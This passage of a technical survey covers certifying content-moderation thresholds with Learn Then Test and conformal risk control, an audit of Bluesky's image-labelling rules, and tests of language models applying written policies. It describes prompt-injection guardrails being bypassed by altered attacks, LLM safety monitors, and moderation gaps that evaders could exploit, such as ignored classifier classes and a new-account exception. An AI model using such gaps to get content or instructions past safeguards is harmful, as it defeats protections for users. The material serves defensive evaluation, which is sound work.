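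Platforms in the European Union also have a legal reason to measure failures, because the Digital Services Act requires them to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the Act doesn't define accuracy, and that the ordinary definition works poorly for rare harms because a filter that never blocks anything scores well. They argue for reporting precision and recall instead, and propose using classifiers to divide posts into groups before sampling, which makes it practical to estimate recall.

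### Choosing thresholds

Labelled samples can also help a platform choose its thresholds. An early study of this problem, *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2022), considers a platform that buys scores for several narrow categories and combines them with AND and OR. The platform needs the thresholds that give the highest recall at a required precision.

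Trying every combination of thresholds quickly becomes impractical, and gradual improvement is difficult because a small change to a threshold usually changes no decisions. Son and colleagues first replace each score with its rank in the sample to make categories with different score patterns comparable. During the search, they treat each threshold as a gradual slope instead of a sudden step, so the program can calculate which way to move it. The search penalizes precision below the target and takes a few seconds.

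They tested it on UnSmile, a Korean hate speech dataset with nine categories, using 3,737 test samples. In the first task, the software removes a post if any of the nine scores passes its threshold. In the second, it clears a post without human review if no score passes its threshold, so recall in this task is the share of harmless posts it clears. The table compares the best of three versions of the method with a model trained for the whole policy.

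| Required precision | Removing posts: tuned thresholds | Removing posts: dedicated model | Clearing posts: tuned thresholds | Clearing posts: dedicated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.4% | 90.7% | 30.8% | 27.6% |
| 95% | 85.1% | 86.9% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| 97.5% | 74.5% | 78.6% | 14.4% | 2.4% |

A threshold of 0.5 for every category reached the required precision only in the easiest case, which was removing posts at 90% precision. Son and colleagues also used 23,596 samples from the video chat platform Azar that professional moderators had labelled. At 98.5% precision, the tuned thresholds had 6.5% higher recall, in relative terms, than thresholds experts had set by hand, and 5.6% higher than those from an earlier optimization method.

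These figures probably overstate performance on new posts, because the method searches for thresholds and calculates precision and recall on the same dataset. The paper describes no separate sample for checking the result. Some of the gain may come from fitting the thresholds to chance patterns in the dataset.

### Why the same sample can't both choose and certify

Suppose a platform tries 20 threshold settings on the same 300 harmful items, and every setting has a true failure rate of 1%. Each setting has a 4.9% chance of blocking all 300. If the settings' failures were independent, the chance that at least one setting blocked all 300 would be 1 − 0.951²⁰ ≈ 63%. The platform would choose that setting and report 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%, although none of the 20 meets this limit. Settings with similar thresholds fail on many of the same items, so the actual chance would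 be lower than 63%, but could still be well above 5%.

The simplest remedy is to choose a setting using one sample and test it once on a second. If the setting fails, the platform can't simply choose another from the first sample and test it on the second, because the second sample would then also influence the choice.

### Learn Then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, show how to test many settings on one sample and still choose freely among those that pass. For a content policy, the procedure is as follows:

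1. Before looking at the labelled sample, list the settings to test, the highest acceptable failure rate and the acceptable chance of certifying a setting that exceeds it.
2. For each setting, start from the hypothesis that its true failure rate is above the limit.
3. Run the setting on the sample and calculate a *p-value*, the chance of seeing so few failures if the true rate were exactly at the limit.
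4. Keep the settings whose p-values are low enough after a correction for the number of settings. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable chance of error by that number.
5. Use any setting that remains.

Suppose the platform combines three thresholds for R2 with four for R1 and tests the 12 resulting settings on 1,000 harmful items. It wants a failure rate of at most 1% and accepts a 5% chance of error, so a setting passes only if its p-value is at most 5% / 12 ≈ 0.42%. Two failures give a p-value of 0.27% and three give 1.0%, so a setting can have at most two failures. A single setting fixed in advance could have up to four.

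The platform can then pick the passing setting that blocks the fewest harmless posts, even if it measures this on the same data. The guarantee holds simultaneously for all the settings that passed, so choosing among them can't invalidate it. If no setting passes, the procedure certifies none.

The number of labelled items a platform needs grows slowly with the number of settings it tests. To certify a failure rate of at most 1% for a setting with no failures in the sample, the platform needs 299 items if it tests one setting, 597 if it tests 20, and 986 if it tests 1,000.

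*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids the correction. The platform orders the settings in advance, usually from strictest to most permissive, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first one that fails. A bad setting can be certified only if the first bad setting in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. This limit holds even if the failure rate doesn't rise steadily along the sequence, as *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) notes in describing a test of 200 evenly spaced thresholds. But a poor order can make the procedure stop early and miss good settings.

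The platform can also test several limits at once, such as missing at most 1% of harmful posts and blocking at most 5% of harmless ones. It calculates a p-value for each limit and uses the largest, so a setting passes only if the evidence is strong enough for every limit.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a simpler method for policies with one adjustable threshold. It requires that making the threshold stricter can never turn a success into a failure. The procedure picks the most permissive threshold that satisfies

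(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × observed failure rate + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit

With *n* = 1,000 harmful items and a limit of 1%, up to nine failures are acceptable. If the policy blocks posts that reach a certain violence score, the platform can set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score among the 1,000 items, so that nine fall below it.

Suppose a new harmful post comes from the same source as the 1,000 items. Ignoring ties, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined order. The policy misses it only if it takes one of the lowest ten places, which has a probability of 10 / 1,001, just under 1%. This argument doesn't require the classifier to be accurate or calibrated. But with a bad classifier, the threshold may be so low that the policy also blocks most harmless posts.

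The guarantee holds on average across all the samples the platform might have drawn. In about 46% of samples, the tenth-lowest score gives a threshold with a true failure rate above 1%, usually by a small amount. A platform that wants 95% confidence that its own threshold's true failure rate is at most 1% should use the fifth-lowest score, which allows only four failures.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if a stricter threshold can sometimes cause a failure, the procedure's average failure rate can be close to 100%. One repair counts an item as a failure at a given threshold if it fails there or at any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can make the chosen threshold much too strict. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), applying the repair to the average failure rate instead of to each item is less strict, but guarantees the limit on failures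 only as the sample size approaches infinity.

A policy with several thresholds usually calls for Learn Then Test. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, uses conformal risk control to set the one threshold that controls invented statements, and Learn Then Test to set the two parameters that control omissions. A content platform could also tie all its thresholds to a single setting that makes the whole policy stricter. It could then use the change impact query from access control to prove that no increase in strictness allows anything new, which is the condition that conformal risk control needs.

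### Use in language-model safeguards

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies Learn Then Test to guardrails that have no threshold to adjust. A general-purpose language model reads an input and answers only "block" or "allow", so the settings to test are different versions of its instructions. A program writes 20 versions using training data, and Learn Then Test uses a separate labelled sample to certify those that miss few enough attacks.

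Jawad and colleagues tried this on two datasets of prompt injections (instructions meant to hijack a language model), with two models and limits of 10%, 20% and 30% on missed attacks. In four of the 12 combinations, none of the 20 versions passed. One reason is that the smaller dataset had only 149 attacks for certification. They accepted a 10% chance of error, and after the correction for 20 versions, a version could meet the 10% limit only if it missed at most five of the 149, about 3%.

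Their second method rewrites the instructions in response to earlier certification results, which would normally invalidate the test. To prevent this, the method limits how much information the search gets from the certification sample. Each check reports only whether the sample confirmed an upper bound calculated from the training data and, if not, a rounded estimate. Each failed check uses up part of a fixed budget, and the search stops when the budget runs out.

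This method certified a version in all 12 cases. The researchers then split one dataset at random 50 times. The method certified a version in 49 of the 50 runs with a 20% limit on missed attacks and in all 50 with a 30% limit. No certified version exceeded its limit on the test data, and missed attacks averaged 9% and 15% respectively. This caution can mean blocking many harmless inputs. With a 10% limit, one certified version missed only 2% of attacks but let through just 58% of harmless inputs.

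Other safeguards adjust a score threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues monitor a model's output as it appears and raise an alarm as soon as a safety score drops too low (*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, 2026). To limit false alarms, they set the threshold by conformal risk control and, separately, by a method with a high-probability guarantee. The limits held on two collections of harmful conversations. The monitor caught almost all harmful outputs in one collection using a detector trained for the task, but less than 80% in the other using a general guardrail. A certified limit on false alarms is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the monitor misses. Schirmer and colleagues also describe how to limit missed harm instead, but when they tried this on mathematical errors, strict limits caused many false alarms.

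They compared their monitor with e-valuator, a 2025 method by Sadhuka and colleagues that accumulates evidence at each step of the output. It caught more mathematical errors in some tests but raised its alarms later. In a related approach, *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses a guardrail to check each claim as a model writes it and conformal methods to bound the risk of the finished text.

*CORA* (2026) uses conformal risk control for an agent that operates a phone. It describes a 1% limit as meaning that at most 1% of the agent's autonomous actions are harmful on average, but its formula counts the harmful actions the agent carries out as a share of all the actions it proposes. If the agent carried out only a fifth of its proposals without asking, up to 5% of those autonomous actions could be harmful within the same limit.

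### When the guarantee stops holding

All these guarantees assume that new posts come from the same source as the labelled sample. Suppose a policy misses 1% of harmful posts, and then a new kind of post that it always misses grows to 5% of all harmful posts. Its failure rate rises to 0.95 × 1% + 5% ≈ 6%. In general, the average failure rate can rise by at most the *total variation distance* between the old and new content. This is the largest difference, over all sets of posts, between the probability that an old post is in the set and the probability that a new post is. The platform can't calculate this distance without knowing what the new content is.

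When the only change is in the mix of familiar kinds of content, the platform can reweight its old sample. Suppose Spanish posts made up 20% of the harmful items in the sample but now make up 60% of harmful posts. Each Spanish item then gets a weight of 3 and every other item a weight of 0.5. Reweighting works only if the Spanish posts themselves have not changed, and it can't correct for a kind of content that the sample never included.

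The platform needs fresh labels for new content. Regular monitoring provides them, but it detects a problem only after some harmful posts have appeared, and it produces false alarms. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, repeated every week on new data, has a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. At Pinterest, after an alert, the system relabels the same items, and experts review the ones that affect the estimate most before anyone treats the change as real.

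A new classifier version also invalidates the certificate, which was based on the old version's scores. The platform can stay on one version where the supplier allows it, and retest the policy on the labelled sample before switching. If the supplier updates the model without notice, as Jigsaw did with Perspective, rescoring a fixed set of posts every day would reveal the change. This check needs no labels, but it doesn't show whether the new scores are better or worse. Retests on the same labelled sample become less reliable if the platform adjusts its thresholds after each one, because it is again using the same data to choose and certify them.

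The labels themselves can be wrong. Suppose 0.1% of posts are harmful, and labellers recognise 90% of them but wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless posts. They would report a prevalence of about 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. If *r* is the share of harmful posts that labellers recognise and *f* is the share of harmless posts they mark by mistake, the *Rogan–Gladen correction* recovers the true rate:

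(measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Dobi and colleagues apply it when *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. But a small *f* is hard to measure. By the rule of three, showing that *f* is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless posts with no mistakes.

The correction also assumes that there is a right answer. When moderators disagree about whether a picture is violent, more labels may not resolve the disagreement, and a certificate based on majority votes covers only the majority's reading of the policy. The platform can report results with and without the disputed items. Suppose a policy blocks all 300 clearly harmful items but allows 8 of 20 disputed ones. The upper bound on its failure rate is 1.0% without the disputed items and about 4.5% if all 20 count as harmful. The relevant figure depends on what the policy's writers meant, so they may need to make the written rule more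 precise.

People who adapt to the filter cause a more serious problem. A random sample estimates how often typical harmful posts get through, but someone evading the filter can learn from what it blocks and post more of what it allows. Jawad and colleagues tested this with up to 100 altered versions of each of 30 attacks. Two guardrails produced by ordinary prompt optimizers each allowed at least one version of about 80% of the attacks, while the guardrail with the strictest certified limit did so for at most two of the 30 (7%). They present this test as separate from the certified guarantee. With only 30 attacks, two failures are compatible with a true rate of almost 20%.

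Platforms can limit repeated attempts, ask testers to look for ways past the filter, and retest often on recent posts. The testers' success rate does not estimate the platform's failure rate, because testers choose their attempts deliberately and may miss methods that other people will use. Recent posts include those methods only after people start using them, and by then some of the posts may already have got through.

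## What deployed moderation systems show

Most platforms keep their rules, scores and decisions private, so outsiders can't check a moderation policy against the posts it handled. Bluesky, a social network with about 41 million users, publishes a stream of all posts and a second stream of the labels its moderation service adds to them. It has also released the code that turns Hive's scores into labels. Singh and colleagues used both streams and the code for the first large-scale audit, published in September 2026.

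### How Bluesky labels images

According to Bluesky's description of its moderation architecture, apps read the labels and decide what to hide or blur. A label doesn't delete a post. If no label arrives for an image, people see it without the warning they would otherwise get.

Singh and colleagues retrieved 10.7 million labelled Bluesky posts from 2025, 9.6 million of them labelled "porn" or "sexual". The median delay between a post and its label was 5.5 seconds for "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude". They concluded that software applies most labels for sexual and graphic images, and that people apply "rude", "intolerant" and "threat". Bluesky's own figures confirm this.

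For the automatic labels, Hive scores each image on 128 classes in 54 heads. Bluesky's rule engine, Automod, uses only 16 of these classes, from 10 of the heads. For example, Automod applies the label "self-harm" when the self-harm score is at least 0.96. The table shows Automod's main conditions and what the app does by default.

| Label | What Hive has to detect | Default in the app |
|---|---|---|
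| porn | sexual activity, realistic explicit content, or certain combinations | hide |
| sexual | sexual intent, sex toys or underwear | warn |
| nudity | male or female nudity, or an undressed person | show |
| graphic-media | heavy bleeding, a corpse or a hanging | warn |
| self-harm | cutting, burning or a suicide method | warn |

Automod checks for "porn" first, then "sexual", then "nudity", and applies the first label that fits, as in a first-match policy. If more than one label fits, the image gets the strictest one. An image that narrowly misses the threshold for a stricter label can therefore get a milder one. Suppose an image scores 0.89 for sexual activity, just under the threshold of 0.90, and 0.99 for nudity. If it meets no other condition for "porn" or "sexual", Automod labels it "nudity", and the app shows it instead of hiding it.

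*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) lists the combinations of classes that lead to each label. An image is labeled "porn" if it scores high for sexual activity, or if it scores high for both "undressed" and sexual activity. The second condition is redundant unless it uses a lower threshold for sexual activity than the first. Running the query that exposed R4 in the example policy on the code would show whether it does, without any images.

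### Precision and recall

Singh and colleagues measured precision on a sample of 1,000 labelled posts, about 111 for each of nine labels, and recall on 1,000 posts drawn at random from everything published on Bluesky. Two of the researchers judged whether each post was unsafe under Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled disagreements. A post counted as unsafe if it deserved one of the labels, including "nudity", which Bluesky allows and shows by default.

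The researchers agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of the labelled posts. This precision ranged from 100% for "porn" to 50.9% for "rude". Missing context may explain some of the difference, since the researchers judged each reply without seeing the conversation around it. Precision was 71.5% for replies and 90.9% for other posts.

The sample gave all nine labels equal weight, although Bluesky applies "porn" over 700 times as often as "self-harm". If we weight each label's precision by how often Bluesky used it in 2025, overall precision rises to about 95%. Both figures count a label as correct if the post deserved any label, so an artistic nude wrongly labelled "porn" would count as correct.

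The random sample contained 27 unsafe posts, and Bluesky had labelled six of them, a recall of 22.2%. Because there were so few unsafe posts, the exact 95% confidence interval is wide, from 8.6% to 42.3%. The recall figure also combines two very different processes.

| Type of harm | Labelled by Bluesky | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms with automatic labels | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
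| Harms that people label | 0 of 17 | 0% | 0–20% |
| All | 6 of 27 | 22% | 9–42% |

Moderators mostly see reported posts, so they can't label everything that breaks the rules. The low overall recall therefore mainly reflects harms such as rudeness and threats. Based on this sample, the system could be anywhere from poor to quite good at applying the image rules.

### A search for missed images

A random sample contains too few missed images to show why Automod misses them, so Singh and colleagues ran a targeted search for more. They started with 336 posts that had one image and one of the five automatic labels. They used an embedding model to convert these posts, and 40 million posts from March to June 2025, into vectors. For each labelled post, they then picked the most similar single-image post that Bluesky had not labelled.

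The researchers ran the labelled posts and their unlabelled neighbours through Hive and the public version of Automod, which flagged 311 of the 336 labelled posts (92.6%) and 47 of the 336 neighbours. They took the first result as evidence that the public rules are a good stand-in for the live ones. They also examined the other 289 neighbours by hand and judged 36 unsafe.

These 36 posts make up 10.7% of the neighbours. Singh and colleagues call this a lower bound on how much recall Bluesky loses, but recall is the share of harmful posts that are caught, and most of the neighbours were harmless. The search also favoured images that resemble known violations, so it can't show how common such misses are across the site. The useful result is the scores of the 36 posts, which fall into two groups.

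In 22 posts, a class that Automod reads scored at least 0.55 but stayed below its threshold. Images of underwear typically missed the 0.98 threshold by only 0.07 or 0.08. The median gap for self-harm was larger, at 0.21, so a typical missed image scored about 0.75 against a threshold of 0.96.

The other 14 posts scored high only on classes that Automod ignores. All 14 scored high for "general_suggestive" (median 0.979), and seven also scored high for visible cleavage (median 1.000).

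### What a check of the rules could have found

A solver could have found the fault behind the 14 posts before anyone uploaded them. It would search for a score vector in which some class scores 1 and no rule adds a label. One solution sets "general_suggestive" to 1 and all 16 classes that Automod reads to 0, which satisfies Hive's constraint that scores within a head sum to 1. A simpler program could compare Hive's list of classes with the names in the rules and print the 112 classes missing from the rules.

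Most of that list would be useless. For example, Hive's blood head includes a class for images without blood, and no policy needs a rule for it. Other classes might have been left out on purpose. According to Hive, "general_suggestive" covers shirtless men and swimwear as well as sexually suggestive poses, so a rule based on this class alone would put a warning on ordinary beach photographs. The strict threshold for underwear suggests that Automod's programmers were already worried about labelling too many such images.

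The check therefore gives the policy's writers a list of classes to decide on. If they record which ones they ignore on purpose, the program only needs to report classes that Hive adds later. To decide about "general_suggestive", they could run a trial rule on stored scores, without adding labels, and examine a sample of the images it selects. A narrower rule that combines this class with a moderate score for sexual intent might catch the suggestive poses and leave out most of the beach photographs.

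Reading the rules reveals very little about the 22 posts below a threshold. The code shows that an image with a self-harm score of 0.75 gets no label, but whether that is a mistake depends on how many harmful and harmless images score between 0.75 and 0.96, which can only be measured with labelled images. Even a low error rate can affect many posts. Bluesky (2026) reports in its transparency report for 2025 that people upload half a million posts with images or video a day, so inaccurate detection in 1% of them would affect up to 5,000 posts a day.

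Reading the rules is enough to predict the largest group of misses in the random sample. Bluesky's policy defines nine labels for harmful content, but Automod's image rules assign only five. All 17 unsafe posts that needed human attention belonged to the other four. Bluesky evidently left those four out deliberately, but a table matching each policy provision to the rules that enforce it would show how much depends on user reports.

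Bluesky's automatic "self-harm" label also has a smaller gap between its definition and its rule. The definition includes glorifying discussions and triggering stories, but the rule uses only an image score. Of the 10,187 posts with this label in 2025, 223 contained only text.

| Missed posts | What the rules show | What else the platform needs |
|---|---|---|
| 17 random posts with harms that people label | no image rule assigns these labels | an estimate of how many such posts users report |
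| 14 images with high scores on ignored classes | no rule reads these classes | the writers' intention, and a sample of the images a new rule would label |
| 22 images below a threshold | images in this range get no label | labelled images from the same range |

### Exceptions and the live system

A rule layer can let content through because of an exception as well as a missing rule. A public copy of Bluesky's image rule contains an exception for new accounts. If Hive's scores would lead to the label "sexual" for a profile and the account is less than two days old, the software sends the moderators a report with the note "possible sexual profile (not labeled yet)" instead of adding the label. A comment in the code describes this as an experiment.

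Until a moderator acts, the profile stays unlabelled even though the classifier detected the problem and a rule matched. Someone could keep using the exception by creating a new account every two days. Automod's programmers clearly intended some delay, so a solver could only report that the exception exists and that it applies however high the scores are. The code doesn't show how often the exception mattered or how quickly moderators responded.

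The same file shows a safer way to test an exception. The software can send an image to a second service that classifies it as safe or unsafe. It still calls Hive and applies Hive's labels, but it records any image that the second service classified as safe and that got a label based on Hive's scores. Bluesky could use these records to estimate how many labels it would lose by skipping Hive for images classified as safe. If 10,000 independent images were classified as safe and none got a label, the rule of three would put an upper bound of about 0.03% on the share of such images that would lose a label. The records would not include harmful images that both services miss.

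Conclusions from Automod's public code may not apply to the live system. The code became public in April 2024, and Bluesky's introduction to it, *indigo/automod*, notes that some real rules will probably stay secret. The public image rule stops immediately if a file is not an image, yet Singh and colleagues counted 2.4 million labelled posts with videos in 2025, so the live service must have had other checks.

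The audit's own comparison supports the same conclusion. The public version flagged 47 images that the live service had left unlabelled and missed 25 that it had labelled. Singh and colleagues had access to a different version of Hive's interface from the one large customers use, which might explain some of these differences. It could also mean that the live system gave different scores to a few of the 22 images that fell below a threshold.

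Bluesky has since also moved its rules from Automod to Osprey, an open-source rule engine from ROOST, according to Chang's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*. Analysts used to ask an engineer to change the code, but now they write rules themselves, and the number of new rules has risen from 13 to 22 a month. Chang doesn't mention whether the image rules moved too. At 22 new rules a month, checking each edit by hand for overlaps with all earlier rules would take a lot of work, so automatic checks would be more useful than before.

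Moderation systems also label posts that they should not. Singh and colleagues found posts with an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back among those labelled "self-harm". The people who posted it were protesting against the erasure of slavery from history. Automod's image conditions include no score for news or historical context, so none of them corresponds to R1 in the example policy. Users can appeal, and Bluesky reversed about 207,000 labels on posts. The median time from posting to reversal was 21 hours for "self-harm" labels and 3.4 days for "sexual" labels.

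### Models that read the policy

Singh and colleagues blame the missed images on the step that turns scores into decisions. They suggest vision-language models, which process images and text together, as a more general approach. A platform would give such a model the written policy and ask whether a post violates it. The model could detect a suggestive pose even if nobody had written a rule for that class.

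Majumdar and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the audit, tested this idea with ModerationBench, a collection of 4,000 Bluesky posts. The collection is split equally among random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled, unlabelled posts that resemble labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. Human annotators judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, 83.7% of the labelled ones, 34.6% of the similar ones and none of those from verified organisations.

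The researchers gave the models increasing amounts of policy text. The shortest version defined the labels in 242 words. Longer versions added Bluesky's community guidelines, detailed rules, or both, for a total of about 3,000 words. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and made their decisions more accurate. The table shows results for the random posts with the full policy. *F₁* combines precision and recall into one number and is low if either is low.

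| System | Precision | Recall | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Bluesky's service | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the best model, Gemini, nearly triples Bluesky's F₁. That conclusion relies on a recall of 0.12 for Bluesky, but the audit measured 0.222. The recall figures in the table are all consistent with a set of 24 unsafe posts, three of which Bluesky had labelled, whereas the audit found that Bluesky had labelled six of 27. With the audit's figures, Bluesky's F₁ would be 0.36, and Gemini's would be about 1.6 times as high.

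Gemini still found many more unsafe posts than Bluesky did. Its recall corresponds to finding 16 of 24 unsafe posts, with a 95% interval of 45% to 84%, which doesn't overlap with Bluesky's interval on either count. But it wrongly flagged about 13 harmless posts in the sample of 1,000. People published 1.41 billion posts on Bluesky in 2025, or about 3.9 million a day. At the same rate, the model would wrongly flag around 50,000 posts a day, so a platform might use it to choose posts for human review rather than to label posts automatically.

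The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of replacing thresholds with a written policy. Most of the unsafe posts that Bluesky missed in the audit's random sample involved harms for which it has no image rule. A model that reads text has an advantage on these posts, but a conventional text classifier with a threshold might also catch many of them, and the benchmark doesn't include one.

The posts that resemble labelled ones are harder for the models to classify, because many look like violations but are harmless. Gemini caught 87% of the unsafe posts in this set, with 80% precision. Bluesky's recall here is zero by construction, because the researchers selected only posts it had not labelled.

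Some harms are harder to detect in text than others. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) tested models on Bluesky posts that all human labellers had labelled the same way. The models recognised about 95% to 98% of rude posts. They missed a much larger share of intolerant and threatening posts, though they almost never flagged a harmless post as either. Unanimously labelled posts are probably easier to classify, so the models would likely do worse on ordinary posts.

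Gemma 4, an open-weight model, processed about 49 posts with text and images a minute using the full policy. At that speed, seven copies could process the half a million posts with images or video that Bluesky receives each day. Giving the model earlier decisions as examples made it more than six times slower and didn't improve its F₁ on random posts.

Models trained specifically for safety did worse than general ones. Using its own list of harms, Llama Guard 4 flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations. With Bluesky's policy, it flagged 4.5%, but it still performed worse than the general model it was built from. A platform can't assume that a guardrail classifier will follow a new policy just because the policy is in its instructions.

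### Exceptions and conditions in written policies

A written policy may not rank its rules by priority, so the model has to work out how to apply them together. In ModerationBench, the models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 often disagreed about whether a post was rude or harmless. When asked for supporting passages, Gemma more often cited the definition of "rude" and Qwen more often cited the exceptions to it. Two human annotators agreed on the better decision in only 40% of these cases, so the policy may be unclear.

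*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models handle interacting rules. It uses 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. A model has to read the policy and list every rule the conversation violates, usually about six.

At the first level, a policy has about 16 rules that the model can judge separately. For example, one rule requires a chatbot that advises on using a person's public posts to say that it isn't giving legal advice. The second level adds exceptions and conditional rules, for a total of about 29. An exception might waive this disclaimer when the user faces an urgent deadline, but require the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer approves. A conditional rule might require written consent if the user asks about location data. The third level has about 33 rules written in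 invented concepts that the policy defines, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety.

The table shows how often models found exactly the right set of violated rules. GPT-OSS-Safeguard is an open model designed to apply policies that its users write.

| Model | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
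| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

An exact match becomes harder to achieve as the list of rules grows. If a model judged each of 16 rules correctly 96.2% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all of them right in 54% of cases. With 29 rules and nearly the same accuracy, 96.4%, that share would fall to about 35%. The longer list alone could therefore explain GPT-5.5's drop from the first level to the second.

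This can't explain the other models' results. By the same calculation, GPT-OSS-Safeguard's error rate per rule rises from about 6% to 13%, and Grok's from about 4% to 6%. Zhang and colleagues also found that exceptions, which make up only about a fifth of the rules, caused most of the second-level errors for most models. In a common mistake, a model wrongly waived the original rule because a phrase resembled the condition for an exception, even though other details ruled the exception out. This is the same kind of unintended permissiveness as R1's, but it comes from a misread sentence rather than an inflated context score.

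Even GPT-5.5 did much worse at the third level, invented concepts, where its error rate per rule rose to about 6%. More reasoning helped at this level but hardly at all with separate rules. The level is deliberately artificial, but platforms do invent their own terms, and a model may fall back on a word's usual meaning when the policy defines it differently.

These figures are somewhat uncertain. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and a majority vote of three models decided which rules each conversation violated. Experts agreed with over 90% of the judgments they reviewed. If just 1% of the judgments on single rules were wrong, a perfect model would match only about 75% of the sets at the second level. Models released since the test may do better.

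### Checking a policy without a rule layer

When a model reads the policy and returns a decision, a solver has no thresholds or explicit conditions to analyse. The software around the model still follows explicit rules, though, and has to handle every possible answer, including a refusal, an unknown label and no answer at all. GPT-5.5 refused to judge 7.9% of the SafePyramid cases. Zhang and colleagues left those cases out of its score, but a platform has to decide what to do with such posts. If its software allows everything that the model doesn't flag, each refusal lets a post through, just as a failed classifier call can. Because there are few possible answers, a program can check them all and prove that none leads to an unintended decision.

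A platform can also check its written policy for overlaps before giving it to a model. ModerationBench's label definitions, which Majumdar and colleagues compiled from Bluesky's documents, put full-frontal nudity under "porn" and non-sexual depictions of full nudity, including artistic ones, under "nudity". A life drawing of a frontal nude fits both. Automod's order and conditions give such an image one label, but the written definitions include no rule for which takes priority. Adding one would help human moderators as well as models.

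A platform has to test policy edits instead of relying on change impact queries. It can run the old and new texts on the same posts and compare the decisions. If none of 3,000 independent posts gets a different decision, the edit probably affects fewer than 0.1% of similar posts. But changing one sentence can alter how a model applies other parts of the policy, so the sample should include posts unrelated to the edit. The platform can then use Learn Then Test to certify a failure rate for the new text.

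A tester can check pairs of posts instead of proving that a policy is monotone. The tester takes posts that the model blocks, adds a further violation to each, and checks that the model still blocks them. Similarly, a blocked post should stay blocked when its news context is removed. One failure proves a fault, but even after a thousand passes the tester knows only that failures are rare for the kinds of changes tested.

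The model's explanations are weaker evidence. ModerationBench counted 177 rules in Bluesky's policy, and 40% of them went uncited by both Gemma and Qwen across the 1,000 labelled posts. Those rules may be redundant, or the sample may contain no posts they apply to. A citation also doesn't prove that the rule determined the decision, because a model can produce a plausible reason for a decision that depended on something else. A tester can check by deleting the cited rule and running the post again. If the decision stays the same, either another rule covers the post or the model wasn't relying on the policy text.

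A platform can also keep an explicit rule layer and use language models only to judge whether each rule's conditions are met. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar approach, asking the model about one rule at a time, along with the exceptions and conditions that affect it. GPT-OSS-Safeguard's exact matches at the second level rose from 2.0% to 42.3%, and GPT-5.5's from 35.3% to 51.5%. The model still had to apply the exceptions, but someone had already matched them to the rules.

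In a full version of this design, a model would answer separate questions, such as whether a post shows violence, whether it encourages self-harm and whether it has news context, and ordinary code would combine the answers. A solver could then check that code for conflicts, gaps and shadowed rules, as it did for the example policy. Labelled samples would show how often the model's answers are wrong. Asking the questions separately takes more computation, since a policy with 29 rules may need 29 model calls per post. The policy writers would also have to spell out every exception, and the system could no longer rely on the model's judgment for posts they had not foreseen.
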